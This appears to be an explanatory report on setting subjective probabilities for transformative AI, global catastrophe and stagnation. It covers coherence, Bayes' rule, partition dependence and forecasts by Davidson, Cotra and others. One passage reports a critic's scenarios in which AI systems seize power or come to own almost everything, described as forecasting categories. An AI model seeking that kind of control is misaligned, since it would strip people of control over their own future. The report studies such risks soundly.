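# Setting subjective probabilities for transformative AI, global catastrophe and stalled progress in good faith

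## What a subjective probability about the future is

A subjective probability, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. People who plan for the long run use these numbers for questions that past cases can't settle, such as whether artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy this century, whether a catastrophe will kill a large part of humanity, or whether economic growth will gradually stop.

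In the *End Notes* to his 2022 book What We Owe The Future, the philosopher William MacAskill sorts possible futures up to 2100 into "approximately four trajectories" and gives a credence for each.

| Trajectory to 2100 | MacAskill's credence |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| World output goes on growing at roughly 2–4% a year, as in the last hundred years | 25% |
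| A global catastrophe leaves billions dead | 10% |

MacAskill says he would give these figures if he had to be precise. More loosely, he puts the likelihood of each of the four between 10% and 50%. He adds that the uncertainty is extraordinary and that a person could very reasonably hold very different views. By the time the book comes out, he writes, "I will probably disagree with several of the numbers I give here". Other writers disagreed with some of them, particularly the 35% for stagnation.

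Even the loose version rules out some combinations of probabilities. The four trajectories are meant to cover every possible outcome, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Anyone who puts stagnation at 50% and faster growth at 30% has 20% left for the other two, and because the range starts at 10%, each must get 10%. The 10% for catastrophe is also at the bottom of its own range, which is odd for a best guess. MacAskill probably meant the range as a rough remark about all four trajectories at once.

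### Probability without a frequency

A subjective probability can express a judgement about an event that has no record of similar cases. *Subjective degree of belief*, on the website Understanding Uncertainty, describes a surgeon who gave the first heart-transplant patient a 70% chance of survival. Nobody had done a similar operation, so the surgeon could not have taken the 70% from a record. But a surgeon in that position still knows a good deal about hearts, the patient and other operations, and the patient still has to decide. MacAskill's 35% also concerns something that happens only once, the twenty-first century. His figure and a great many ordinary judgements would have no meaning if probability were only a matter of frequency, which is how many people learn it. On that view, a coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of a long run of tosses come up heads.

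In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that nearly all practical planning depends on judgements about what is likely. His example is a company budget, which is calculated from conjectures about costs, output and sales. Unless someone judges those conjectures likely, the budget is only an exercise in arithmetic. A person who could build a car in an hour for 30 lire and sell it at once for 100,000 would be a millionaire within a day. That calculation is correct, but it gives no one a reason to start making cars, because its assumptions are so unlikely.

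De Finetti argues that past cases matter to a budget only so far as they make something seem likely now. If conditions for a new business look likely to differ sharply from anything earlier businesses met, a sensible planner will budget for the unusual conditions that seem likely, not the usual ones that don't. So a good budget is not simply one whose assumptions resemble those of similar businesses in the past, a definition that would reintroduce frequencies.

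He also doubts that a long-run frequency is the right quantity even where records are plentiful. If a country's infant mortality falls towards zero year after year, the frequency of infant death over an endless series of births also tends to zero. But infants are still dying this year, and an insurance company that priced its policies on the long-run frequency would go bankrupt. It needs a probability for the births it is insuring now. Past frequencies are still evidence for a credence, often the best there is, but the person who holds the credence has to judge how well they fit the case.

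### Fair odds and coherence

If 35% is not a frequency, it needs another definition, or two people who say "35%" might mean quite different things. De Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey defined it through betting. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if growth stagnates this century and nothing otherwise. A person with a credence of 35% should regard 35 as the fair price for it, which is equivalent to odds of 65 to 35 against. The price divided by the prize is called the betting quotient.

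A price of 35 is fair if the person is as willing to sell the ticket at that price as to buy it. An analyst who would gladly buy at 35 but refuse to sell thinks stagnation is more likely than 35%, whatever number they report.

Prices of this kind can be inconsistent. Suppose someone pays 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if A happens, and 60 for a ticket that pays 100 if A does not happen. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer spends 120, collects 100, and loses 20 whether or not A happens. Prices can also be too low. Someone who sells both tickets at 40 takes in 80 and must pay out 100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Even slightly inconsistent prices guarantee a loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with credences of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial pays $1.02 for tickets that together return exactly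 $1.

Credences are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, of which the basic ones are these:

- No probability is below 0.
- A statement that must be true has probability 1.
- If two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

If a person's betting quotients break one of these axioms, it can be proved that some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955, that if the quotients obey the axioms, no finite set of ordinary bets guarantees such a loss.

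The third axiom matters most when the subject is a list of futures. If MacAskill raised catastrophe from 10% to 20% and left the other three figures alone, the four would add up to 110%. He would then be ready to pay 110 for four tickets, exactly one of which pays 100. An analyst who raises the probability of one future has to lower the others by the same total, and should be able to say which of them have become less likely and why.

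One objection is that nobody is going to run these bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this and adds that an incoherent person can refuse to gamble, may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit the mistake, and might even profit, since the same bets in reverse guarantee a gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek turned this last possibility into a mock "Czech Book" argument for breaking the axioms. So the threat of losing money cannot be what is wrong with incoherence. Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency, and the objection is much weaker against that reading. The two tickets on A and not-A together guarantee 100, so someone who values them at 120 has put two prices on the same thing.

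The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* record that some philosophers think the fair price of a bet measures the wrong quantity, and with catastrophe it plainly can. A ticket that pays 100 if billions die is worth little to a buyer who expects to be among the dead or expects money to be worthless afterwards. The buyer might offer 1 for it and still think catastrophe 10% likely. Growth that made everyone very rich would distort prices in a similar way, because an extra 100 would matter less to the winner. The remedy is to treat the bet as a thought experiment, with a prize that somebody is sure to collect and that is worth the same in every future. Some people would still decline to name a price, so the betting test would not give a number for them, and Understanding Uncertainty counts this as a real limit on the method.

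### Combining credences

Coherence also governs credences that depend on other credences. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. The rule of total probability combines conditional probabilities into an overall figure by multiplying the probability of each possible case by the probability of the outcome in that case, then adding the results.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance this century of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The analyst puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 20% if it arrives and at 2% if it does not. Then:

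overall risk = (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11

The overall risk is 11%, and 10 of those 11 points come from the futures with transformative AI. If the same analyst, asked directly, puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 5%, the estimates are inconsistent, because the AI futures alone contribute twice that. The rule doesn't determine whether to raise the 5%, lower the 20% or lower the 50%. People who estimate each figure on a different day can easily miss the inconsistency.

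By the same rule, someone who keeps the 50% for transformative AI but wants the overall risk to stay below 1% must put the risk given transformative AI below 2%, even if every other danger is zero. That is a strong claim about how safe such AI would be, and it needs its own argument.

### Changing a credence when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule describes how to update a credence on new evidence. A hypothesis gains credence from evidence to the extent that the evidence was more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is easiest to use in its odds form.

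new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which a card game can illustrate because every quantity is known. In another note to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill calculates that a player of Texas Hold'em poker, whose hand comes from two private cards and five shared ones, has a 4.8% chance of three of a kind. If the two private cards are a middling pair, the chance rises to 11.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The old odds are about 1 to 20. Players who end up with three of a kind hold a private pair one time in seven, and other players about one time in eighteen, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.6. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 1 to 7.6, which is 11.7%.

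The likelihoods used to forecast the future of AI can't be counted the way poker hands can. An analyst at 50% for transformative AI has odds of 1 to 1. If a new result seems twice as likely in a world where transformative AI is on its way as in one where it is not, the odds become 2 to 1 and the analyst's credence rises to 67%. The arithmetic is as certain as in the poker case, but "twice as likely" is a judgement, and a second analyst may think the result equally likely either way and not update at all. Two people can therefore both follow Bayes' rule, read the same news and still hold very different credences.

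### Why coherence is not enough

An analyst who gave stagnation 97% and each of the other three trajectories 1% would be coherent. No bookmaker could make a sure profit from those figures, and the analyst could update them by Bayes' rule. But the figures could still be baseless, as in de Finetti's example of the car factory, where the sums are right but the entries are made up. Coherence tests only whether credences fit together, so something else must connect them with the world.

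Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things turn out true, is one such connection. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also has to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

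Figures like MacAskill's have a more basic problem, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together and his four figures concern a single century, which will turn out only one way. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that will slightly favour someone who said 1% over someone who said 10%, but it will refute neither. Analysts can check their calibration on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and a good record there is some reason to trust their judgement. It is uncertain how far a good record on questions like next year's election supports trusting their forecasts of the world economy in 2100.

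### Good faith

There is no known frequency to base these probabilities on and no result to wait for, so readers have to ask how the analyst arrived at them. In this report, an estimate is in good faith if the analyst would accept it as fair odds on either side of a bet, and would have given the same reasons the same weight if they had pointed the other way.

The first condition rules out probabilities that the analyst does not believe. An analyst fails it if they tell a funder that catastrophe has a 10% chance but would privately be delighted to sell a ticket that pays out on catastrophe at a price that implies a 5% chance.

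The second is for numbers that the analyst does believe. Suppose an analyst reads a survey in which experts expect transformative AI soon, calls it the best evidence available and raises the estimate. Had the same experts expected it late, the analyst would have said that experts are poor at forecasting and changed nothing. Each reaction sounds reasonable alone, but together they break the rule of total probability, which requires today's credence to equal the average of the credences the analyst might hold after reading the survey, each weighted by its probability. If the analyst starts at 50% and either result is equally likely, going up to 60% on one result requires going down to 40% on the other. The two moves can differ in size. If the first result was 80% likely, a rise to 55% on that result requires a fall to 30% on the other. But a survey that could only raise the estimate is no evidence,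 and the analyst should already have been at the higher figure.

Outsiders can seldom see whether an estimate meets the second condition. MacAskill writes that he gives his credences partly to explain why he concentrates on the problems he does. A high figure for stagnation fits well with a book that treats stagnation as a serious problem. This is not evidence of bad faith, since people who think stagnation likely will naturally write about it. But a reader cannot tell from the four figures alone whether the analyst's worry about stagnation came before the estimate or resulted from it, and even the analyst may not know.

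Whether a probability was set in good faith is separate from whether it was accurate. The surgeon's 70% could have been an honest estimate based on everything known about the operation, whether the patient lived or died. An analyst who picks a figure to please a funder can happen to be close to the truth, and one who weighs the evidence fairly can be badly wrong because that evidence was thin or misleading.

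## Defining the futures before giving numbers

An estimate made in good faith can still mislead a reader who thinks it answers a different question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on risks to humanity. Its 169 forecasters included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median forecast was a 74.8% chance that by 2100 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Their median forecast was a 2.75% chance that world output in any year by 2100 would exceed its previous annual peak by more than 15%.

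Many people would call either event "transformative AI". If one analyst quoted the first figure and another the second, they would seem to disagree by a factor of 27, even though the same group gave both figures. The forecasts are old, since the tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, but the gap between them still shows how much a probability can depend on the definition.

People given a written definition may still have something else in mind when they answer. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists gave a median probability of 15% for "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined by the same 115% rule. When asked, without the label, whether output would pass the 115% mark by 2100, they gave a median of 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. The label probably made some of them think about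 the technology and forget the 115% rule.

### Lists of futures

Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* describes three ways the present era of steady growth could end. In stagnation, growth slows and more or less stops. In an explosion, it accelerates until the world economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour. In a collapse, a catastrophe destroys civilisation or kills everyone, and growth never returns to today's level.

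Karnofsky argues that growth of a few percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concedes that some technology might make this possible, but doubts it.

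This is a good argument about the next ten thousand years, but it has almost no bearing on the next seventy-five. From 2026 to 2100, growth of 2% a year would make the economy about four times as large, and growth of 3% about nine times. Neither economy would be close to a limit set by the number of atoms. A list of futures for this century therefore needs a fourth entry, in which growth continues through 2100, even if it must end eventually.

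The three possibilities can also follow one another. By Karnofsky's arithmetic, an economy that doubled every year would reach the same physical limits within about 250 years, and growth would then have to slow. Whether that history counts as explosion or stagnation depends on the year in which someone assesses it.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, take a much longer view, up to a trillion years, and use four classes:

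- status quo, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
- technological transformation, in which radical breakthroughs put it on a different course;
- astronomical, in which it spreads beyond Earth.

Baum and colleagues' list has no separate class for stagnation. If the economy stopped growing in 2060 and stayed level, Karnofsky would call that stagnation, but it could count as the status quo on their list. They admit that "status quo" is fuzzy, since it could mean that the state of the world continues, that its trends continue, or that the changes in its trends continue. For example, if economic growth falls by a third of a percentage point every decade, that is the status quo if the term means that the slowdown continues, but not if it means that growth rates stay the same.

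They also accept that some scenarios fit several classes, since a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to space settlement. This overlap does no harm in a paper that maps out a field of study, but anyone who put probabilities on the four classes would count some futures twice, and the total could exceed 100%.

### Where each future begins

Definitions of an AI transformation measure either the economy or the machines. Growth of 15% a year would double world output in about five years, compared with more than twenty years at 3%. Explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year, would double it in under three years. The 115% rule compares each year with the best earlier year to exclude recoveries. If output fell by 20% and then rose by 20%, it would still be 4% below where it started.

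A 2017 survey of AI researchers asked when unaided machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Hadshar cites the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's observation that this is a stronger condition than transformative AI, because machines that only complement human workers could also transform the economy. Machines might also be able to do all human work while laws, energy shortages or a preference for human staff kept growth below 15%. Neither event guarantees the other, so a probability for one cannot be used as a probability for the other.

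The simplest measure of a catastrophe is the number of deaths. A threshold of a tenth of humanity means about 800 million deaths, while "billions" means at least two billion, or roughly a quarter of humanity. An event that killed one billion people would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one.

Extinction also needs a careful definition, as Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry can only be premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster if humans slowly evolved into another species. The best extinction-based definition Greaves can find is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under this definition, an AI that killed every human would not have caused an existential catastrophe if the AI was intelligent and sentient and survived. Many people who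 give a probability for extinction would not expect the definition to exclude this case.

Greaves thinks extinction is too narrow a test. Survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. But nobody living shortly after such a takeover could be certain that it was permanent. Greaves therefore prefers to define existential catastrophe by how much of the future's *expected* value an event destroys. That definition is reasonable for judging how bad an event is, but less useful for a forecast that somebody has to check in 2100, because people would still disagree about what to expect.

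The Forecasting Research Institute chose a definition with numbers in it. For a 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They counted an event as an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct or suffered an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning one of two conditions that begins before 2100 and lasts at least a million years:

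- world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, about a hundredth of its 2022 level;
- the human population stays below 1 million.

On this definition, the worried group gave a median of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%, on a wider question that covered the next thousand years and added very low human well-being and the loss of half the population to the list of bad outcomes from AI. Since the question changed both the period and the outcomes, we can't tell from these figures how much each change mattered. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the thousand years, so the longer period explains a good part of the narrower gap.

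One critic objected that the institute's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expect from AI takeover. The critic doesn't see why the economy would collapse if AI systems seized power, and thinks the systems would more likely run a booming economy and keep some humans alive, perhaps with a billionth of the available resources. In another of the critic's scenarios, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning almost everything without killing anyone. Humanity would lose control of its future in both scenarios, but neither would meet the definition.

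The institute's researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but had struggled to find wording that anyone could check. Their worried advisers had thought that extinction and collapse covered enough. The researchers had also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32%. The sceptics' was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The critic is right on substance, because the definition omits permanent disempowerment without collapse, which is a coherent possibility. If the critic's proportion is right, 5% on the institute's definition corresponds to 20% on the critic's.

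Stalled progress has at least two meanings as well. Stagnation is a lasting slowdown of the whole economy towards zero growth. An AI stall is a period in which AI capabilities stop improving, or improve far more slowly, and it could happen while the economy kept growing at 3% a year. An analyst who expects today's AI methods to stop yielding much improvement has a reason to raise the probability of an AI stall, but would also need a reason to think nothing else would keep the economy growing before raising the probability of stagnation.

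A deliberate pause in AI development counts as a stall if we define a stall only by capabilities, but not if we define it as researchers hitting a technical barrier. The difference matters for planning because governments could lift a pause in a month but couldn't remove a technical barrier by changing policy. It seems best to count both as stalls and estimate the probability of each separately.

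### Futures that overlap

An AI takeover during an economic boom counts as an explosion by its growth rate and as an existential catastrophe by its effect on humanity. A war that kills a third of the world's people and leaves the survivors too poor to rebuild is a catastrophe, and it also counts as stagnation by its growth rate. How an analyst classifies such cases can greatly change the headline probabilities.

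Suppose an analyst gives an AI boom a 30% chance, thinks one boom in three would end in an AI takeover, and gives all other catastrophes a 5% chance. If takeovers count as catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe is 15%. If they count as booms, it is 5%. The analyst's beliefs are the same in both cases, but a reader given only the probability of "catastrophe" would get a very different impression from each.

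### How the list changes the numbers

Even when the futures on a list don't overlap, the way they are described can affect the probabilities people give them. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge the probability of descriptions of events rather than of the events themselves. In the theory, each description brings supporting evidence to mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis is its support divided by the total support for it and its alternative. "Unpacking" a hypothesis by naming specific ways it could come true usually increases its support.

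Suppose a person thinks of 10 units of support for "catastrophe" and 90 for "no catastrophe", and so judges the probability of catastrophe to be 10%. If they think of 20 units when the event is described as "catastrophe from war, pandemic, climate change or AI", and still 90 for "no catastrophe", their judged probability rises to 20 ÷ 110, or 18%, though they have learned nothing new.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested whether naming more possibilities changes the probabilities doctors give. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other diseases. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diseases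 and "none of the above" received 69% in total, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students in Toronto judged only two outcomes, the averages added up to 99%. One group gave an average of 78% for surviving the hospital stay, and another gave 21% for dying during it.

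Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect that doesn't depend on reminders. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), they argue that people start by giving every item on a list an equal probability and then adjust too little. They call the result partition dependence. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe in a chapter of *Experimental Business Research* (2005) how Fox and Clemen tested it on members of the Decision Analysis Society, who study this kind of judgement professionally. The members predicted the size of their society in five years' time. One group saw five ranges, with only the top one above 1,000 members, and gave that range a median probability of 12%. The other group saw five ranges, with four above 1,000, and gave those four a total of 27%.

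Knowledge reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Fox and Clemen asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Most of the students knew nothing about the Jakarta index. The median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when one of the four ranges covered that outcome and 75% when three did, exactly as if each range had been given an equal share. For the more familiar NASDAQ index, the figures were 25% and 50%.

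In one experiment, Chicago students gave a median probability of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the week, but 15%, close to one in seven, when asked whether the week's hottest day would be Sunday. Later work suggests that this effect of wording is real but less dependable than these results imply. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, repeated most of the study with 603 Americans and mostly replicated its findings, with weaker effects. It found no consistent support for the effect in one of the judgement questions or in the experiment on choices.

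Our knowledge of the world economy in 2100 is surely closer to the students' knowledge of Jakarta than to their knowledge of the NASDAQ. Equal shares for four futures would be 25% each, and three of MacAskill's four figures are within ten points of that. His figures may be exactly what he believes, but he might have given different ones for a different list. An analyst who split catastrophe into war, pandemic and AI, but left continued growth as a single row, would probably give catastrophe a higher total.

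Every list has this influence, and a longer one doesn't always make estimates more accurate. Appendicitis is an obvious possibility in a patient with abdominal pain, so the longer list probably helped the Stanford doctors. In the heart-attack experiment, naming an outcome made estimates less accurate, since every group overestimated its outcome compared with the frequencies in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which at least stops one future from seeming more likely because somebody described it more fully.

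### A list without gaps or overlaps

A usable list of futures needs an end date, something to measure and a rule for cases that fit more than one description. The list below covers 2027 to 2100. A future belongs in the first row whose test it passes.

| Order | Future | Test | A case that is easy to misplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global catastrophe | One event, or a chain of connected events, kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | A war in 2040 kills 15% of people and the economy never recovers |
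| 2 | Growth takes off | World output in some year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year | AI causes a boom in 2050, then output levels off |
| 3 | Stagnation | World output grows by less than 1% a year on average from 2081 to 2100 | Growth fades over decades with no single cause |
| 4 | Continued growth | None of the above | Governments pause AI, and output still grows by 3% a year |

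The last row covers any case the others miss, and taking the rows in order puts each case in only one. Catastrophe comes first so that its row includes the whole probability of catastrophe by 2100. Classifying each case by its earliest event would work too, but a boom in 2050 that killed billions in 2060 would then count as growth, and the catastrophe row would understate the danger.

Other thresholds would be just as legitimate, provided the analyst sets them before giving any numbers. The table uses total output, so if the population shrank by 1% a year while output per person grew by 1%, output would hardly change and the case would count as stagnation, even though people were getting richer. AI could also change working life completely while growth peaked at 8%, which would count as continued growth in the table. The probability of transformative AI in the Industrial Revolution sense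 therefore needs a separate estimate.

Loss of control needs its own question, because it can happen in any row where people survive. The critic of the institute's definition suggested asking whether the AI systems in charge have the power to kill or torture humans easily. That question has an answer in principle if it is asked about the end of 2100, and it avoids the problem of permanence. A takeover during a boom then stays in the second row with a "yes" beside it, and the analyst can add up the "yes" cases across the rows without counting any twice.

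An analyst can also check for partition dependence by working through the rows in order as a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the analyst gives catastrophe 10%, a take-off 40% if there is no catastrophe, and stagnation 30% if there is neither. The four rows then get 10%, 36%, 16.2% and 37.8%, which add up to 100%.

Yes-or-no questions also bias estimates, towards 50%. Someone who knew nothing and split the probability evenly would give catastrophe 50% when asked about it alone, and 25% when filling in all four rows at once. So it is worth doing both. An analyst who gets 20% for catastrophe one way and 12% the other has not yet settled on a credence, and should work out which reasons they weighed differently.

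## Setting a probability for transformative AI

An analyst can base a probability for transformative AI on several kinds of indirect evidence. Seventy years of failed attempts to build human-level AI give a starting figure. The history and theory of economic growth are evidence about how such AI would affect the economy, while measurements of computing power and of AI systems' abilities are evidence about when it will arrive. Averaging these would make little sense because they concern different questions.

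### A starting figure from ignorance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day before. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n trials with the same result, the probability of that result next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

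Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. If each year counts as a trial, they have failed 70 times. The chance of another failure is 71/72 next year, 72/73 the year after, and so on. Over ten years that gives:

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. By the end of 2100 it is 74/145, or 51%.

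The rule assumes that the first trial has a 50% chance of success, which is a strong opinion even though the rule looks neutral. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson points out that anyone who applied it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. With months as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The choice between months and years hardly matters now, since 840 months without AGI give a 12.5% chance for the next ten years. The early overconfidence still matters, because lowering the 50% to correct it also lowers today's figure.

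Davidson keeps Laplace's way of updating but lets the analyst choose the first-trial probability. In his preferred version, if that probability is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For AGI, where each trial is a year of work, Davidson settled on a first-trial probability of 1/300 and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He based this on comparable efforts, including 11 major scientific and technological advances that took a median of 75 years, though he calls all these arguments fairly weak.

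If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 70 failures reduce it only to 1/370. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 10/379, or 2.6%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. A starting chance of 1/100 would give 5.6%, and 1/1000 would give 0.9%. The result therefore depends far more on the first guess than on the long record of failure. An analyst who wants a very low figure from this method has to believe that AGI should have looked hundreds or thousands of years away before anyone began work on it.

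Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as a trial. This raises the estimate because both quantities grow quickly. If computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, that year contains 96 trials. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with years as trials, 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computing power. For the computing-power estimate, he also gave half the weight to a later starting date. With a high first-trial probability and a late start, that version gave 28%.

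Davidson then combined the versions, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and got an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and roughly 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible put the 2100 figure anywhere from 5% to 35%. These estimates are now out of date. He described the exercise as the view of someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI still did not exist, so it leaves out evidence such as ChatGPT.

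### Growth history and theory

Later in 2021, Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. The historical record offers some support for both answers. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. But over 10,000 years, world growth has sped up, first passing 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. If the next tenfold increase came as quickly as that pattern suggests, growth would reach 30% within decades. One curve fitted to the long record has output reaching infinity in 2047, which is impossible, so its projections can't be fully trusted.

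Some economists explain both trends with a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier. After that, extra output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. AI that could replace human workers, including researchers, would restart the loop, because society could spend extra output on more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

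Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the argument into a simple model:

Y = A × K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is the stock of machines, including the AI systems that do the work. The exponent β measures how much output rises when the stock of machines grows. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output at a given level of technology. Since some of the output funds research, technology improves too, so output more than doubles and growth accelerates.

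Ideas do get harder to find. By one estimate for the United States, a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 0.32%. Growth in the model still accelerates if β plus 0.32 is more than 1, so any β above 0.68 is enough. A second calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu assumes no new technology. If the hardware for an AI worker costs about $15,000, an economy that invests a fifth of its output, about what Western countries have historically saved, could add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But the $15,000 figure assumes software that uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain, so the calculation describes what would happen after a very large technical success.

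Economic growth of 30% a year would be about ten times the current rate and has no precedent. This is a reason for a lower probability of transformative AI, but it can't justify one near zero, because growth of 3% had no precedent in 1400 either. The historical case for another jump in growth also relies on poor ancient data, and it is weaker if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change in how people produced things and not a stage in a long acceleration.

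Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose AI does 90% of all tasks at no cost, people have to do the other 10%, and more AI work can't make up for a shortage of human work. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise tenfold but no further. Whether that counts as a take-off depends on how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise over 10 years is growth of 26% a year, and over 30 years it is 8%. Shortages of energy, land and factories could cause similar delays.

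Laws could also slow the change. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that it would generally need lasting worldwide coordination, which they doubt governments could maintain. That conclusion seems hasty, because hospitals, courts and building sites already operate under rules that assume human staff, and many countries could each keep those rules without coordinating.

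Economists have mostly expected steady growth. In one survey that Davidson cites, every expert gave at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey did not mention AI or the longer history of accelerating growth, and its participants rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

Davidson, in a summary for his then employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more, and he also thought a lasting slowdown was plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth were "about even". Both estimates depend on a judgement about whether AI that can replace workers will arrive and another about what it would do to growth, and the growth models help only with the second.

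### Dates from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as *Biological Anchors*, was the best-known attempt to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. It used the human brain to estimate how much computing power training such a system would take, then projected when somebody could afford that much. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, and gave it a probability of about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

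The forecast depends heavily on the estimate of how much computing power transformative AI requires. If the computing power developers could afford doubled every two and a half years, an estimate a thousand times too high would put the date 25 years too late. If affordable computing power grew 2.6-fold every year, the same error would put the date about 7 years too late.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would produce much better AI, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Writing in early 2026, he puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that Cotra got the hard part of the problem, the required computing power, seriously wrong. Both points are fair, because the general approach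 worked well but a planner who used the date would have prepared for the wrong decade.

### Dates from measured progress

Newer forecasting models start from what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is roughly how long a coding task they can complete, measured by the time a human would take. A forecaster can extend the trend until the horizon is long enough for AI to replace programmers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this method to estimate when the "automated coder" will arrive, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

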